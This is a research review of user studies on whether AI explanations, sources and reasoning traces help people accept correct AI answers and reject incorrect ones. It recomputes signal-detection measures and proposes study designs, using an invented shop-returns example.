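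Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations really improve people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but their study doesn't show that other explanations fail to help. They say only the group with two-sided explanations accepted more correct answers and rejected more incorrect ones than people who saw answers alone. Their table of acceptance rates shows that people with reasoning summaries also did both, accepting 66.0% of correct answers (compared with 60.4% for answers alone) and 51.0% of incorrect ones (compared with 54.2%). False trust was also lower in all four groups with explanations than in the group without. Two-sided explanations may still be the best choice, and people who read them did accept the fewest wrong answers.

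Two-sided explanations might make people who already know the answer less accurate. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, their judgements were 80.0% accurate with the answer alone and 61.5% accurate with a two-sided explanation. When they said they could not solve the problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 56.7% with the explanation. These subgroups are small, but a list of possible mistakes could plausibly make a knowledgeable person doubt a correct answer.

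Participants' ratings of whether an explanation helped were a poor guide to how well they judged the answer. When they rated a reasoning trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgements were right. They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

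### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* had more precise results because each of its 308 participants judged one answer of every type. The d′ and c values were again calculated for this report, this time from the paper's reported rates of agreement with the AI.

| What people saw | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with incorrect answers | d′ | c |
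|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The d′ values are negative because the researchers kept only questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the differences between rows are more informative than the values themselves. Sources alone raised agreement with correct answers and reduced agreement with incorrect ones, increasing d′ by 0.49. Explanations alone increased it by 0.17, which could easily be chance, and made people more willing to accept any answer. When people had both, they agreed with incorrect answers almost as often as when they had neither.

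These sources were three links to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. A product that cites irrelevant or unreliable pages might not get the same benefit, especially since some participants said links made an answer more credible.

Explanations also helped people when they contained visible contradictions. Three of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers contradicted themselves. For example, one said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with incorrect answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers didn't add these contradictions to the model's output, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. None of the explanations for correct answers contradicted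 themselves, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also lead people to reject a correct answer.

### Whether people check the evidence

Of the 308 participants in that experiment, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked in all four of the tasks that offered links. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on the tasks (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1). People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with.

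People check much more often when the evidence is on the same page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people acted as fact-checkers. For each of eight claims, they saw an AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two short evidence documents beside it. They then chose to use the verdict or do more research. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

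Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones, for a d′ of 0.99. The d′ was almost the same whether the AI explained its verdict (0.98), explained its uncertainty (1.03) or gave no real explanation (0.98). It was far higher than in the experiments on science problems and difficult trivia, but this doesn't prove that the evidence helped, because every group could open the documents. The claims were also different, and choosing "do more research" is easier than declaring an answer wrong.

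Explanations seemed to reduce checking. Without a real explanation, 83% of people opened all of the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of people who had one. In this experiment, people with real explanations were no worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the evidence. If an explanation had misquoted the evidence, people who skipped the documents could not have noticed.

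Warren and colleagues report that, across all participants, people who trusted the AI more also used more of its verdicts (r = 0.43). But within each of the three groups, they report a negative correlation, from −0.17 to −0.35. Both results could be true only if the groups differed greatly in trust and in how many verdicts they used. They found no significant difference in either, so one set of correlations is probably a mistake.

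### When explanations help people catch mistakes

The LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues is the clearest case in which explanations helped people both accept the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six. The researchers measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers for which students chose the right answer instead.

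| What students saw | Agreed with correct answers | Recovered from incorrect answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Recovery is harder than rejection, because a student can reject the AI's answer and choose another wrong option. These figures therefore don't give a d′. The paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so at least one set may be a copying error. The averages are consistent with one another, though. Even with the AI's explanations, students failed to recover from more than half of its mistakes.

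In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, explanations didn't show this benefit. Students who saw the AI's explanations agreed with 84.2% of its correct answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its mistakes, the lowest rate of any group. Those who saw its probabilities recovered from 37.5%. Neither agreement nor recovery differed significantly between groups, so the experiment isn't good evidence that explanations hurt.

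Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. But ChatGPT-5 answered and explained the LSAT questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles, so some or all of the difference could be due to ChatGPT-5 giving better explanations.

Alternatively, the LSAT explanations may have been easier to check. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2024), argues that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the AI's answer. An LSAT question contains the whole argument, so a student can compare each step of the explanation with the text. A person reading about the population of Brazil can't do that without outside information, unless the explanation contradicts itself. This may also be why people in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues followed the AI more often with neutral explanations,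 often when it was wrong. I find this account more convincing than one based only on subject matter, but to test it, researchers would need to vary how checkable the explanations are while keeping the task and the model the same.

### When better understanding should lower trust

A model can deserve distrust because it treats people unfairly, though most of these experiments treat a wrong answer as the reason for distrust. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, 818 people saw charts explaining a model's recommendations on whether to approve loans. In a test, the original model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

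Among the 438 people in the first part of the study, those who understood the model better trusted it less (r = −0.28). Perceived bias accounts for most of this link. Each extra point on the comprehension test went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.63 fewer points of trust for each point of comprehension. Comprehension had no significant link with trust once the researchers controlled for perceived bias.

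Those correlations can't establish causation, so the researchers also ran experiments. When they replaced the model with a fairer one, trust rose by 0.44 standard deviations, although the new model was slightly less accurate (79.0% compared with 81.4%). People were right to trust the original model less if the question was whether it should decide who gets a loan. The trust scale didn't test whether they could tell which of its individual predictions were wrong.

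Trust also changed for reasons unrelated to whether the model deserved it. Using the same biased model, the researchers compared a simple chart with one whose extra information made the bias less noticeable. Comprehension was almost the same, but trust was 0.20 standard deviations higher with the second chart. People also trusted the model more when they expected it to give them a loan. If researchers counted any rise in trust as a success, they would prefer the chart that hides the bias, so they should decide before the study whether the AI deserves more trust or less.

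### A clear explanation of the wrong policy

In the returns example, the explanation gives the intended reading of the assistant's answer, but the shop may accept only blue pumps. The first two rows below use the invented posting rates from the earlier design. The third is for a hypothetical case where customers also see the shop's policy beside the explanation, and the last is for one where everyone posts their pump. The money columns give the total gain or loss for 100 customers whose grey pumps the shop will accept and 100 whose pumps it will refuse. As before, the refund is £40 and the shop sends refused pumps back for free.

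| What customers see or do | Posted, answer true | Posted, answer false | d′ | c | Postage £4 | Postage £30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and placebo | 55% | 50% | 0.13 | −0.06 | £1,780 | −£950 |
| Answer and explanation | 80% | 75% | 0.17 | −0.76 | £2,580 | −£1,450 |
| Answer, explanation and policy | 82% | 25% | 1.59 | −0.12 | £2,852 | £70 |
| Everyone posts the pump | 100% | 100% | – | – | £3,200 | −£2,000 |

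As in the earlier design, the explanation makes customers more willing to post the pump but no better at telling whether the answer is true, so c falls and d′ hardly changes. Adding the policy raises d′ because customers can check the answer against it.

The last two columns show why a better d′ doesn't always mean a better result. When postage costs £4, a customer should send the pump if there is more than a 10% chance of a refund, so posting every pump earns the most. When postage costs £30, the chance of a refund has to be above 75%, and only the customers who can see the policy make money. A strongly negative c is therefore sensible when acting on a wrong answer does much less harm than ignoring a right one.

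A study of whether customers can recognise a false policy has to show that policy to every group, but the vague answers in *Hide or Highlight* left out the false claims.

The same customers could also rate their trust in the assistant and estimate the chance that the shop will accept a grey pump. If customers with the explanation estimate 85% on average but the shop accepts half of the pumps, they are overconfident by 35 percentage points. If customers who can see the policy estimate 85% when the shop accepts grey pumps and 20% when it doesn't, their average is 52.5%, close to the true rate. Their estimates also distinguish the two cases, which an average trust rating would not show.

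### One session, many errors and older models

Participants spent only about 15 minutes in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* and about 30 in the fact-checking study, whereas regular customers find out over time whether the assistant was right. Researchers could study this by bringing people back for several sessions and telling them the outcome of each decision. If people learn only that the assistant is often wrong, they should accept fewer answers, both correct and incorrect, and c should rise. If they learn which answers to doubt, d′ should rise as well.

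The AI also made far more mistakes than most people would tolerate. Half of its answers were wrong in the studies of science problems, trivia and fact-checking, and 40% were wrong in the LSAT experiment. The error rate affects which explanation looks best. If only 5% of answers were wrong and people in the study by Palod and colleagues kept the same acceptance rates, false trust would fall to 3.9% with one-sided explanations and 3.5% with two-sided ones, nearly eliminating the difference. Accuracy would be 73% with one-sided explanations and 67% with two-sided ones, the reverse of their order in the study, and both would be below the 95% that someone would get by accepting every answer.

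People's acceptance rates would probably change, since they would be likely to trust an assistant more if it was usually right. That could make its rare mistakes harder to catch. Unlike false trust and accuracy, H and F don't automatically change with the share of wrong answers, so they are better for comparing studies with different error rates. They still need testing at a realistic error rate.

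These results may also not apply to newer models. The trivia answers came from GPT-4o in the summer of 2024, the fact-checking verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, and the science answers from DeepSeek R1, all older than the leading models of late 2026. A newer model may contradict itself less often, which would remove one of the clues that helped people reject wrong answers. It may also state its uncertainty more accurately, which could help people judge the answers. Researchers who want natural mistakes from a stronger model will probably need harder questions, and participants may find those answers harder to judge too.

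Repeating an old experiment with a new model would therefore change both the explanations and the mistakes. To separate these effects, researchers could keep the original questions and wrong answers and have the new model write only the explanations. They could then run a second version with the new model's own mistakes. If people accept wrong answers more often in the first version than in the original experiment, the new explanations are more persuasive. If acceptance rises only in the second version, the new mistakes are probably harder to spot.
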